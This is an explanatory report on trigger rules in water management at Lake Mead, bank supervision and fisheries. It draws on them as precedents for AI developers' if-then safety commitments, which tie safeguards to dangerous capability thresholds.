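# Trigger-based rules in other fields as precedents for AI safety commitments

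## The parts of a trigger rule and the reason for writing one

A trigger rule is an advance commitment to take a stated action when a stated condition is met. Fisheries managers use such rules to cut catches when a stock shrinks, bank supervisors use them to deal with failing banks, and health authorities use them to decide when an outbreak counts as an emergency. Since 2023, several AI developers have made commitments of this kind, promising to have specified safeguards in place if one of their models shows a given dangerous capability. These commitments are only a few years old, so most of the evidence on whether trigger rules are kept comes from other fields.

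### A rule for a reservoir

Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam on the Colorado River, supplies water to Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. In a normal year the three states may use 7.5 million acre-feet between them. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) In 2005, during a long drought, the river's reservoirs were falling fast. The US Department of the Interior had no detailed criteria for changing how it ran them, and states upstream and downstream gave the Secretary of the Interior conflicting advice. In 2007 the department adopted the *Interim Guidelines for the Operation of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* from the Bureau of Reclamation, its agency that runs the dams. Lake Powell is the reservoir upstream of Lake Mead. The guidelines tie the three states' allowance to the height of Lake Mead's surface above sea level.

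| Projected level on January 1 | Allowance for the three states (million acre-feet) | Cut from normal (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,075 feet, below 1,145 | 7.5 | none |
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 7.167 | 333,000 |
| 1,025 to just under 1,050 feet | 7.083 | 417,000 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 7.0 | 500,000 |

California keeps its full 4.4 million acre-feet in every row. Arizona takes nearly all of the cut and Nevada the rest.

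The *indicator* of a trigger rule is the quantity on which the rule depends. At Lake Mead, it is a forecast of the lake's level on January 1. Reclamation makes this forecast the previous August, using a study that it updates every month, so water users learn of a cut about four months before it begins. The *thresholds* are the values of the indicator at which the rule requires action, here 1,075, 1,050 and 1,025 feet. The *response* is the action the rule prescribes, here a smaller water allowance for the whole next calendar year.

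A trigger rule also needs someone to take the measurement and someone to act on it. Reclamation does the measuring and the Secretary of the Interior makes the decision, so a single department holds both jobs while the states bear the cuts. Whoever computes an indicator has some power over which side of a threshold it lands on, even for something as easy to gauge as a lake. In August 2022 the Interior Department projected that Lake Mead would physically stand at 1,040.78 feet at the end of the year, but it set the next year's cuts from a figure of 1,047.61 feet. It had held 480,000 acre-feet back in Lake Powell and counted that water as though it had already flowed down to Lake Mead. The higher figure fell in a band of 1,045 to 1,050 feet, according to WaterWorld's *Interior announces actions to protect Colorado River amid drought*. The physical figure lay below that band, which was one of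 the finer bands that a 2019 drought plan had added to the original tiers. A Reclamation spokesperson told CNN (2022) that the aim was to keep the accounting "operationally neutral", which is a fair reason, since the water was still in the river system and the states downstream had not used it.

An *escape clause* is a provision, written in advance, that allows departure from the rule in stated circumstances. The guidelines bind the Secretary "unless extraordinary circumstances arise", and give examples that include dam safety, public health and other emergencies. The list ends with unforeseen activities "arising from actual operating experience", which could cover a great deal. In 2022 the department announced that it would use this clause to limit the next year's releases from Lake Powell so that the reservoir would stay above 3,525 feet.

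The last part is a *penalty* for ignoring the rule. The shortage tiers include no penalty for a Secretary who fails to declare a shortage. A neighbouring provision does include one, for California, which had to reduce its farm water use to meet a series of dated benchmarks. If California missed a benchmark, then until it caught up, the usual allocation of surplus water in years of high lake levels would stop, and surplus water would be available only when the reservoirs were close to spilling.

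### Why commit in advance

A Secretary with good data and good intentions could, it seems, decide each year how much water to release and do at least as well as a table written in 2007. Fischer (1988) recounts that, until 1977, discretion also appeared to economists to be better than rules for monetary policy, because a policymaker who was free to choose could adopt any good policy that a rule would prescribe.

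Kydland and Prescott (1977) found the flaw in this reasoning in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, part of the work that won them the Nobel Prize (2004) in economics. One of their examples is about houses on a flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that families would gain 10 by building there instead of elsewhere, that floods would cost them 50 without levees, and that levees would cost the public 30. The best plan is to refuse to build levees, because families who believe the refusal will build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, the government will build the levees, since spending 30 is better than letting the families lose 50. Families can predict this, so they build on the plain, the government builds the levees, and society ends up 20 worse off than if they had built elsewhere.

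This is *time inconsistency*: the best plan made today stops looking best when the moment to carry it out arrives. Kydland and Prescott put the general case in two periods. Social welfare S depends on the policies π₁ and π₂ and on people's decisions x₁ and x₂. People choose x₁ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and then x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who arrives in the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ for which

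∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, judged from the start, has a further term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The first factor is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, which in the example is the effect of expected levees on house-building. The houses are already there by the time of the levee decision, so the policymaker leaves the term out. The two conditions agree only if the term is zero, either because expectations of the later policy do not change what people do earlier or because the change does not affect welfare.

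In Kydland and Prescott's argument, even a competent, honest policymaker who weighs all the future consequences of each decision does worse than a rule would. This happens because no mechanism makes a later policymaker take account of how people acted earlier because they expected the decision. Kydland and Prescott proposed a simple rule, since the public can easily see when a policymaker departs from one, together with institutions that make the rule slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years.

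The same reasoning applies to a reservoir. A farmer who expects the Secretary to waive a cut may plant an orchard that needs water every year, and a city may approve houses on the same expectation. In the next drought, the trees and residents will need water, and a waiver will seem like the decent choice. The Lake Mead rule is simple in the way Kydland and Prescott wanted, but easier to change than they would have liked, because the Secretary may modify it after consulting the seven states of the river basin, with no fixed delay.

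### The opposite worry

A rule may fit badly when circumstances change. In *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Buol and Vaughan (2003) return to the flood plain example and imagine that a river that seldom floods sweeps away homes. The victims took no foolish risk, but under a rule of no relief they get no help. Buol and Vaughan also note that discretion can avoid time inconsistency in some conditions. An official who is insulated from politics and known for keeping his word could help the victims of a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a building boom. They think discretion is most valuable where the environment is uncertain and the public believes what officials announce.

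Drafters can solve part of the problem by writing foreseeable variations in circumstances into the rule. Buol and Vaughan distinguish rules that prescribe the same conduct in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A trigger rule is of the second kind, but it can account only for circumstances that its drafters thought of.

Lake Mead shows how far off a sensible draft can be. The largest cut in the 2007 guidelines was 500,000 acre-feet a year. A 2019 plan added further cuts, but the lake kept falling. In August 2026, CBS News' *Drastic water cuts issued for California, Nevada and Arizona from drought-stricken Colorado* reported that it had recently reached its lowest level since it began filling nine decades earlier. The 2007 rule was about to expire and the seven states could not agree on a successor, so that month the Interior Department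 (2026) issued a ten-year framework and new operating guidelines. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that these cut the three states' use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, two and a half times the 2007 maximum. They also declare a shortage for both 2027 and 2028, so no August projection will decide whether there is one. Interior will write new guidelines every two years, within limits set by the framework. This gives Interior more discretion, and Nevada sued within days.

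### From automatic to advisory

An *automatic* trigger leads to a response without a further decision by the people it binds. An *advisory* trigger recommends or permits a response and leaves the decision to someone. Most rules fall somewhere between the two, and the 2007 guidelines by themselves include triggers at several points on the scale.

The shortage tiers are close to the automatic end. The Secretary must use the August projection, which determines the row of the table that sets each state's water. At that stage the states have no vote and the Secretary cannot change the amount. A much looser provision applies below 1,025 feet. The Secretary must consult the states every year on whether the lake is likely to drop below 1,000 feet and, if so, discuss "further measures", but the rule does not specify what those measures must be. A third provision, closer still to the advisory end,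 allows the Secretary to review the plan halfway through the year and decide that a different tier should apply.

Time inconsistency is a reason to make a trigger more automatic, while concern about unforeseen facts is a reason to make it more advisory. A broad escape clause can make a seemingly automatic trigger advisory in practice, so the wording of the main rule alone does not determine how automatic the trigger is.

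### Five outcomes

Three things can happen once the indicator crosses a threshold. One is that the people responsible *follow* the rule. In August 2021 the Bureau of Reclamation projected that Lake Mead would be at 1,065.85 feet the following January, about 9 feet below the first threshold, and the first shortage in the lake's history took effect for 2022. Arizona gave up 512,000 acre-feet, about 18 percent of its annual share, under the 2007 guidelines and the 2019 plan combined.

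Decision-makers may *override* a trigger rule by choosing not to carry out the response even though the indicator has crossed the threshold. Under the tiers for Lake Powell, the US Department of the Interior should have released 7.48 million acre-feet of water in 2022, but it released only 7 million. An override may be lawful, and escape clauses exist to make some overrides lawful.

Or they may *rewrite* the rule, changing the threshold or the response when the rule is about to bind or has just done so. The 2007 guidelines raised California's farm benchmark for 2009 from 3.53 million to 3.60 million acre-feet because work on lining a canal was running late. The reason was specific and public, but the state still got an easier target two years before the deadline.

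The other two outcomes concern the fit between the indicator and the harm. A *missed event* occurs when the kind of harm the rule was written for happens without setting off the trigger. A *false alarm* occurs when the trigger fires without that harm. Both can happen even when everyone follows the rule. Suppose that Reclamation projects 1,080 feet in August and a dry autumn brings the lake down to 1,070 by January. No shortage applies that year, and the Secretary cannot correct this missed event in the mid-year review, which for Lake Mead allows only increases in deliveries. If the August projection is instead too low and a wet winter refills the lake, the Secretary can use the same review to correct the false alarm by restoring deliveries.

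### The same form in AI

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on early versions of the idea with the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, set out *if-then commitments* in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They take the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ..." Where necessary, the developer delays deployment or further development until the mitigations are in place. In his main example, the model can advise a malicious person without relevant expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire, which corresponds to a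 threshold. He recommends a buffer, so that developers act when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire, much as Reclamation acts on a forecast of the lake's level. He also saw the form as a compromise between people who expect such capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive, since each side can sign without conceding that the other is right.

An AI trigger rule has the same parts as the one at Lake Mead, but several are harder to supply. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean asking novices to make and release a weapon, so developers rely on easier substitutes such as tests of biological knowledge. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever be certain that a model lacks the capability. When the commitment is voluntary, as in the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then, the developer measures, decides and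 bears the burden of the response, with little outside enforcement. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would apply if a rival outside the commitment came close to building more capable models. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to take over once practice had shown which rules were workable.

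## Choosing what to measure in a weak bank

Lake Mead's level is a good indicator because it closely tracks what water users care about, the amount of water in the lake. Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank can repay its depositors, which no instrument measures directly because a bank's assets are mostly loans and bonds whose value depends on the future. Since 1992, US supervisors have used the bank's *capital* as the indicator. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, so it shows how much the bank can lose before depositors' money is at risk. Under a rule called *prompt corrective action*, supervisors must restrict a bank more severely as its capital falls and eventually close it. Supervisors have mostly followed the rule, but the banks that triggered it have still failed at great cost, and in 2023 two large banks failed without triggering it.

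### Why Congress wanted a rule

From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 insured banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions in the United States closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Treasury and Federal Reserve, gives these figures. Critics blamed *forbearance*, a supervisor's choice to delay or soften action against a failing institution. Supervisors had spent long periods working with the managers of troubled banks, hoping that the banks would grow out of their problems.

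Deposit insurance makes this kind of patience expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank owes its depositors $100 million and its assets are worth $97 million. Closing it now costs the insurance fund $3 million. If it stays open, its owners can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. If they win, they own a bank worth $7 million. If they lose, the fund pays $18 million, and they are no worse off because their stake was already worthless. The bet loses money on average, but it favors the owners and triples the fund's expected cost to $9 million. A supervisor may still prefer to wait, because closing the bank brings a certain loss today and the bank might recover. The supervisor faces the same time inconsistency problem as the government that builds the levees.

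The audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how supervisors had handled 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards at the start of 1988. Its report, *Bank Supervision* (1991), describes capital as a *lagging indicator*, one that moves only after the trouble has begun. Weak management typically led to careless lending, then bad loans, then poor earnings, and only then a loss of capital. In reports written before 1988, examiners had identified serious problems with management at 47 percent of the banks, with assets at 61 percent and with earnings at 71 percent.

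Even so, supervisors had often held back. They had used the strongest measures open to them at 15 of the 22 banks where capital recovered and managers fixed the underlying cause. They had chosen not to use them at 14 of the 20 banks where neither happened. The link was statistically significant, but it does not prove that firm treatment caused the improvement, because supervisors picked which banks to treat firmly.

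GAO proposed a series of tripwires, the earliest of which would apply while a bank still looked healthy. Poor internal controls would trigger a response before any loans went bad, and problems with assets, earnings, management or liquidity (the ability to make payments when they are due) would trigger a stronger one before capital fell. Supervisors could waive a response if they documented their reasons. The bank regulators agreed that they should look beyond capital, but they doubted that anyone could quantify the quality of management, and they wanted to keep their discretion.

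Congress adopted part of this in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. Section 38 of the amended deposit insurance law tied mandatory responses to capital, which a Senate report called "a strong, objective measure of an institution in trouble". Section 39 dealt with everything else and originally required numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. Congress dropped the numerical requirement in 1994 after complaints about the burden on banks, and regulators issued broad guidelines the following year. This left capital as the only indicator with mandatory responses at fixed thresholds.

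### Five categories and a deadline

Section 38 sorts banks into five categories by three ratios. Two of them divide capital by *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safer assets count for less. One of these uses Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' equity, and the other adds items such as some subordinated debt. The third, the *leverage ratio*, divides Tier 1 capital by unweighted total assets. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds that applied from 1992 through the financial crisis, and the inspectors general list the restrictions.

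| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio, % | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | No brokered deposits without an FDIC waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital, no brokered deposits |
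| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 | In addition, normally an order to raise capital and limits on deposit interest rates and officers' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Normally a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Brokered deposits are money that brokers place with banks, and they tend to leave quickly. A bank must pass all three capital ratio tests to count as adequately capitalised. GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent, which is undercapitalised only because the last ratio is too low.

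Many of the restrictions take effect automatically by law as soon as a bank enters a category, and the supervisor only sends a letter notifying the bank. Others, such as forcing a sale of the bank, require a decision. The bank's regulator and the FDIC can extend the 90-day deadline if they agree, and document, that another course would better serve the law's purpose. After 270 days, a receiver or conservator must take over unless both agencies certify that the bank is viable. Supervisors may also move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. Only one federal regulator used this power between January 2006 and March 2010, and it did so twice.

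### Prompt closures, large losses

Supervisors kept to the deadline during the financial crisis. Of the 117 banks that became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010, they closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, under permitted extensions. They did not repeat the long forbearance of the 1980s for banks at this stage.

The rule did much less to limit losses. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Among the 299 that did not fail, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund. Only the remaining 30 were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the list.

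Another 25 banks failed without first registering as undercapitalised. The median loss to the fund was 29.1 percent of assets for these banks and 27.7 percent for the 270 that had gone through the process. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in one group, GAO could have missed a modest benefit, but not a large one. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the crisis years were an unusually hard test because troubled banks could not raise new capital. GAO replied that the rule matters most in periods of distress.

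The losses were high mainly because the banks' books overstated their assets. A bank closed with equity of 2 percent of assets can cover its debts only if its books overstate those assets by no more than 2 percent. The FDIC's advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks at a median of 36 percent below book value, although this was the price for an immediate sale and the fund could expect to recover more. Judged by their books, banks in this crisis closed earlier than those of the 1980s and early 1990s, with median equity a quarter before failure of 1.76 percent of assets, against minus 1.03 percent in the earlier crisis. The fund still lost about 25 percent of failed banks' assets, compared with 21 percent before. FDIC officials warned that the 25 percent figure was an estimate that could change over five to ten years.

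Banks also report their own capital. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst supervisory rating had to make material corrections to their reports, which generally lowered the capital they reported. Many banks therefore fell suddenly to a lower capital category. The inspectors general reviewed 108 failed banks that had been undercapitalised and found that only 22 had passed through all three of the lowest categories. Twenty had dropped straight from well or adequately capitalised to critically undercapitalised, leaving no time for the milder restrictions to work.

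Examiners had usually recognised the trouble before the banks failed. In the inspectors general's 120 loss reviews, examiners had given the banks one of the two worst overall ratings a median of 275 days before failure, but the banks became undercapitalised only 107 days before. According to GAO, half of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Among banks that failed later, the share was about 22 percent. Examiners said that good earnings and capital had seemed to limit what they could do about a bank's risks. A rule based on capital therefore did little to help them act against risky lending while it was still profitable.

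GAO tested other indicators and found that several gave one or two years' warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised a bank's estimated chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. In a model that combined such indicators, the banks that failed without becoming undercapitalised had an average estimated chance of failure of about 20 percent in early 2008, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

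An earlier trigger would also fire at more banks that survive. Between January 2006 and March 2010, supervisors classed 679 banks as problem banks that never became undercapitalised, and by the end of 2010 only 25 of them had failed. A mandatory response tied to that rating would have applied to the other 654 as well. It is hard to say how many of those would have been false alarms, because formal enforcement action may have helped them survive. In a sample of 118 of these banks, 96 percent had been subject to such action.

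Supervisors thought the rule had other benefits. It gave state officials a clear point at which to close a bank when they were under pressure to keep it open. The 90-day period let buyers inspect a failing bank, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. The restrictions kept weak banks from paying dividends or funding growth with brokered deposits. FDIC officials also said that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. A comparison of failed banks cannot measure this effect, because a bank that raised capital in time is not among the failures.

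### Bond losses that capital does not show

Capital ratios can miss losses from rising interest rates as well as from bad loans. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and owes $92 billion, mostly to depositors, leaving $8 billion of equity. Half of its assets are ten-year bonds that pay 1.5 percent a year, the going rate when it bought them. If the going rate rises to 4.5 percent, buyers will pay about 76 cents on the dollar for these bonds, and the bank will have lost about $12 billion.

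Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so the books still show equity of $8 billion. That gives a leverage ratio of 8 percent, well above the 5 percent that a well-capitalised bank needs. The risk-weighted ratios are higher still, because safe bonds have low risk weights. At market prices, though, the bank owns $88 billion and owes $92 billion, so its economic equity is minus $4 billion. If it had to recognise just over $6 billion of the $12 billion loss, it would be critically undercapitalised.

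Such a bank can survive if its depositors stay and accept low interest, because the bonds will eventually repay in full. If many depositors leave at once, it must sell bonds at 76 cents on the dollar. None of the three ratios measures how likely that is.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, took deposits mainly from venture-backed companies. Its assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent for 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. A large share of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, and depositors above the limit are more likely to withdraw money in times of stress.

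At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent, above the average for companies its size. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, whose ratio had been 10 percent. Neither bank's capital fell low enough to trigger prompt corrective action before it failed. The FDIC first estimated that the two failures would cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion, and GAO later put the net loss at $3.2 billion.

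Federal Reserve examiners had raised concerns about liquidity and risk management at Silicon Valley Bank since 2018. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how the bank tested whether it could withstand a loss of funding. The bank had about three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve's manual contained an advisory trigger with no threshold. It gave examiners ten factors to weigh in deciding whether to escalate, including the number of open concerns, but did not specify how many were too many. Federal Reserve officials defended this approach, arguing that specific criteria would leave examiners little room for judgement when new risks emerged.

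GAO recommended that Congress consider triggers other than capital, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. It had made a similar recommendation to the regulators in 2011, when 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed favoured changing the rule. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. FDIC officials told GAO that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, and the 2011 study partly supports this objection. None of the financial ratios in GAO's model measured interest-rate risk. The model also treated a large holding of securities as a sign of safety, since a bank can sell securities to raise cash, so Silicon Valley Bank's bonds could have made the bank look safer.

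One way around this is to measure how long a bank has left a known problem uncorrected, so that supervisors do not have to predict what will cause the next crisis. In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider enforcement action when a serious concern remained uncorrected, or came up again, at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who thinks escalation unnecessary must justify that in writing. Signature Bank left some liquidity recommendations open from 2018 until it failed, so the new procedure would have made examiners consider escalation as early as 2019, though it would not have required them to escalate. The FDIC told GAO that it intended to make action mandatory.

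Other changes had stalled by that November, when GAO issued a follow-up report, also called *Bank Supervision* (2024). The Federal Reserve had agreed in March to write clearer escalation criteria but had not yet done so. It had no enforceable section 39 standards on corporate governance and risk management. It had also never completed a rule, required by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for early intervention at large bank groups based on more than capital. Officials said other rules achieved much of what Congress had wanted but acknowledged that some substantive parts remained undone.

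### Bonds with a trigger in the contract

Another design puts the trigger in a contract instead of the law. After the 2008 crisis, banks began to issue bonds that convert into shares, or lose their value, if the bank's capital ratio falls to a stated level. This reduces the bank's debts when it needs relief, without requiring a supervisor's decision. But the ratio is as slow to fall as the ones in prompt corrective action, and investors can anticipate the trigger, a problem that trading halts and money-market fund limits show more clearly. Contracts therefore commonly add another trigger, which applies when the authorities judge that the bank can no longer survive on its own.

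Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had issued many such bonds, called Additional Tier 1 or AT1 bonds. *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (finanzen.ch, 2026) recounts that on March 15, 2023, during a run on the bank, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the government announced that UBS would take it over. By the end of the month Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion francs in emergency liquidity. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the bank lacked cash and confidence, and its capital ratio had not revealed the problem.

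As part of the rescue, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16 billion francs. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* notes that shareholders received compensation in the takeover while the bondholders lost everything. The bondholders argue that shareholders should have borne the losses first. The Swiss government and FINMA answer that investors should have known the conditions in the contracts.

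In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court annulled the write-off in a partial decision on complaints from about 3,600 investors (SRF, *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme*). The court found that FINMA's order lacked a sufficient legal basis. Khosa's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (2026) adds that the court questioned whether the legal and contractual conditions for a complete write-off had been met. Khosa's law firm represents bondholders in a separate claim against Switzerland, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the ruling. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the rescue met conditions that drafters had written years earlier. A plain ratio trigger would largely have avoided that question.

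FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling while it considers the case. In a separate dispute, the court held in September 2026 that banking law allowed the authorities to cancel bonuses owed to senior Credit Suisse staff. That decision rests on a provision about pay at banks that receive state aid, so it does not settle whether FINMA had the power to wipe out the bonds. The appeal over the bonds was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court*, and the bonds remain worthless until the court rules.

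## Setting the threshold and the response for a fish stock

Fisheries managers, like bank supervisors, have to act on a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Scientists estimate the size of a *stock*, a population that managers treat as a unit, from catch records, research surveys and samples of landed fish. A *harvest control rule* then sets the allowed catch from that estimate. Prompt corrective action has a handful of steps, and some banks fell past several at once. By contrast, most harvest control rules reduce the catch gradually as the estimate falls, so their designers must decide at what stock size the cuts begin, how steeply they deepen and whether fishing ever stops.

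### From an estimate to a catch

A stock assessment is usually a computer model that follows each year's young fish as they grow and die. Scientists adjust the model until its simulated catches and survey results resemble the real ones. The two outputs that matter most for the control rule are *spawning stock biomass*, the total weight of the fish old enough to breed, and *fishing mortality*, written F, the rate at which fishing kills fish. Because this rate applies continuously to the fish that remain, an F of 0.30 for a year would remove 1 − e^(−0.30), or about 26 percent of the fish, rather than 30 percent, if nothing else killed them.

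Managers compare these outputs with *reference points*. A target reference point marks a state they want, often the one that gives *maximum sustainable yield* (the largest catch that the stock can support year after year), while a limit reference point marks a state they want to avoid. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, 2016) describes the reference points of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic. Its biomass limit, Blim, is the level below which a stock probably produces too few young. Because an assessment can be wrong, ICES also uses a higher precautionary level, Bpa. If a stock is estimated to be at Bpa, there is a 95 percent probability that the true stock is above Blim. The gap between the two levels widens as the assessment becomes less certain.

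According to ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* (2022), the organisation applies its own general rule where governments have not agreed on a plan or where it considers their plan too risky. The rule is

advised F = target F × min(1, B ÷ trigger B),

where B is the spawning stock forecast for the start of the year in question. The target is the rate that gives maximum sustainable yield. Above the trigger biomass the advised rate equals the target, and below it the rate falls in proportion to the stock.

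Suppose the target rate is 0.30 and the trigger is 100,000 tonnes. A stock of 60,000 tonnes is at 60 percent of the trigger, so the advised rate is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the assessment wrongly puts the same stock at 75,000 tonnes, the advised rate is 0.225. The error enters the calculation twice, because managers then multiply the rate by the same estimate to get the catch in tonnes. The table below assumes, for simplicity, that boats catch only spawning fish and that no fish grow or die of other causes during the year.

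| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Advised rate | Allowed catch (tonnes) | Share of the true 60,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 0.135 | 5,700 | 9% |
| 60,000 | 0.18 | 9,900 | 16% |
| 75,000 | 0.225 | 15,100 | 25% |

The full rate of 0.30 would take 26 percent of the stock. Overestimating the stock by a quarter therefore cancels almost the whole cut when the stock is already well below the trigger.

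### Ramps and cliffs

The ICES formula is a *ramp*. By itself it would allow some fishing however small the stock became, though ICES adds more caution below Blim. On the US west coast, the Pacific Fishery Management Council manages many groundfish stocks with the 40-10 rule, a ramp that reaches zero before the stock does. Cuts begin when a stock falls below 40 percent of its unfished size, and the allowed catch then drops in a straight line to zero at 10 percent. If the unfished stock in the example were 250,000 tonnes, cuts would begin at 100,000 tonnes and fishing would stop at 25,000. At 60,000 tonnes the 40-10 rule would allow a catch of about 12,100 tonnes, compared with 9,900 under the ICES formula. At 30,000 tonnes it would allow 1,700, compared with 2,600.

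A *cliff* rule closes a fishery when the stock falls below a single threshold. The cod fishery on the southern Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, has been under a moratorium since 1994. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, the intergovernmental body that manages it, has had a control rule for it since 2007. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies of Harvest Strategies in Global Fisheries* (2016), boats may not target the cod until there is less than a 10 percent chance that the spawning stock is below 60,000 tonnes. In 2016 the stock was at 64 percent of that level, so the fishery remained closed.

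When a stock is near the threshold, a cliff puts managers under far more pressure than a ramp does. Suppose a rule allows fishing at the full rate of 0.30 above 100,000 tonnes and none below. An estimate of 102,000 tonnes allows a catch of about 26,400 tonnes, and an estimate of 98,000 allows nothing. Under the ICES ramp, the lower estimate would still allow 25,000 tonnes. The two estimates differ by only 4 percent, while Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring a relative harvest rate strategy for moderately data-limited fisheries management*, assume an error of roughly 20 percent for a survey. With a cliff, a fleet's whole income can depend on a defensible choice about how to treat one year's data, which gives the fleet a strong reason to contest that choice and a minister a strong reason to listen.

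If a rule lowers the catch limit gradually as the stock declines, each dispute is over a smaller cut, but each concession is also easier to grant. A rule that closes the fishery at a threshold has an advantage here, because anyone can see whether the fishery is still open when it should be closed. State bank regulators valued the fixed closure deadline for a similar reason.

Measurement error also affects cliffs and ramps differently. Under a cliff, an error matters only when it moves the estimate across the line, causing either a needless closure or full-rate fishing on a stock that needed rest. In the earlier example, a cliff at 100,000 tonnes would have closed the fishery whether the estimate was 60,000 or 75,000 tonnes. Under a ramp, every error below the trigger changes the catch somewhat. Neither design cuts the catch when the assessment puts a weak stock above the trigger, which is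 the reason for setting the trigger well above the level that managers fear.

The rule for sardines off the US west coast combines a closure with a gradual approach to it. The allowed catch is

(biomass − 150,000 tonnes) × fraction × 0.87.

The fraction varies between 5 and 15 percent with sea temperature, and the share of the stock in US waters is 0.87. Fishing stops at 150,000 tonnes, three times the 50,000 at which managers would class the stock as overfished. At 160,000 tonnes the formula allows only about 400 to 1,300 tonnes, so the fleet loses little catch if an error in the estimate puts the stock just below the cutoff. The rule closed the fishery for the 2015–16 season. Pew, which campaigns for rules of this kind, reports that the industry had expected the closure and generally supported it. Sardine fishers also knew of an earlier closure that lasted from the 1950s into the 1990s.

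### Floors and caps

Fishing businesses need some stability, so managers often limit how low the catch may go or how fast it may change. These limits can prevent the ramp from reducing fishing as the stock shrinks. Canada's rule for sablefish off British Columbia cuts the harvest rate in a straight line to zero, but it also guarantees a quota of 1,992 tonnes, about half of the catch just before the rule. Managers applied this floor in 2015–16. A fixed tonnage is a larger share of a smaller stock, so once the floor applies, the fishing rate rises as the stock shrinks, whereas the ramp would have lowered it.

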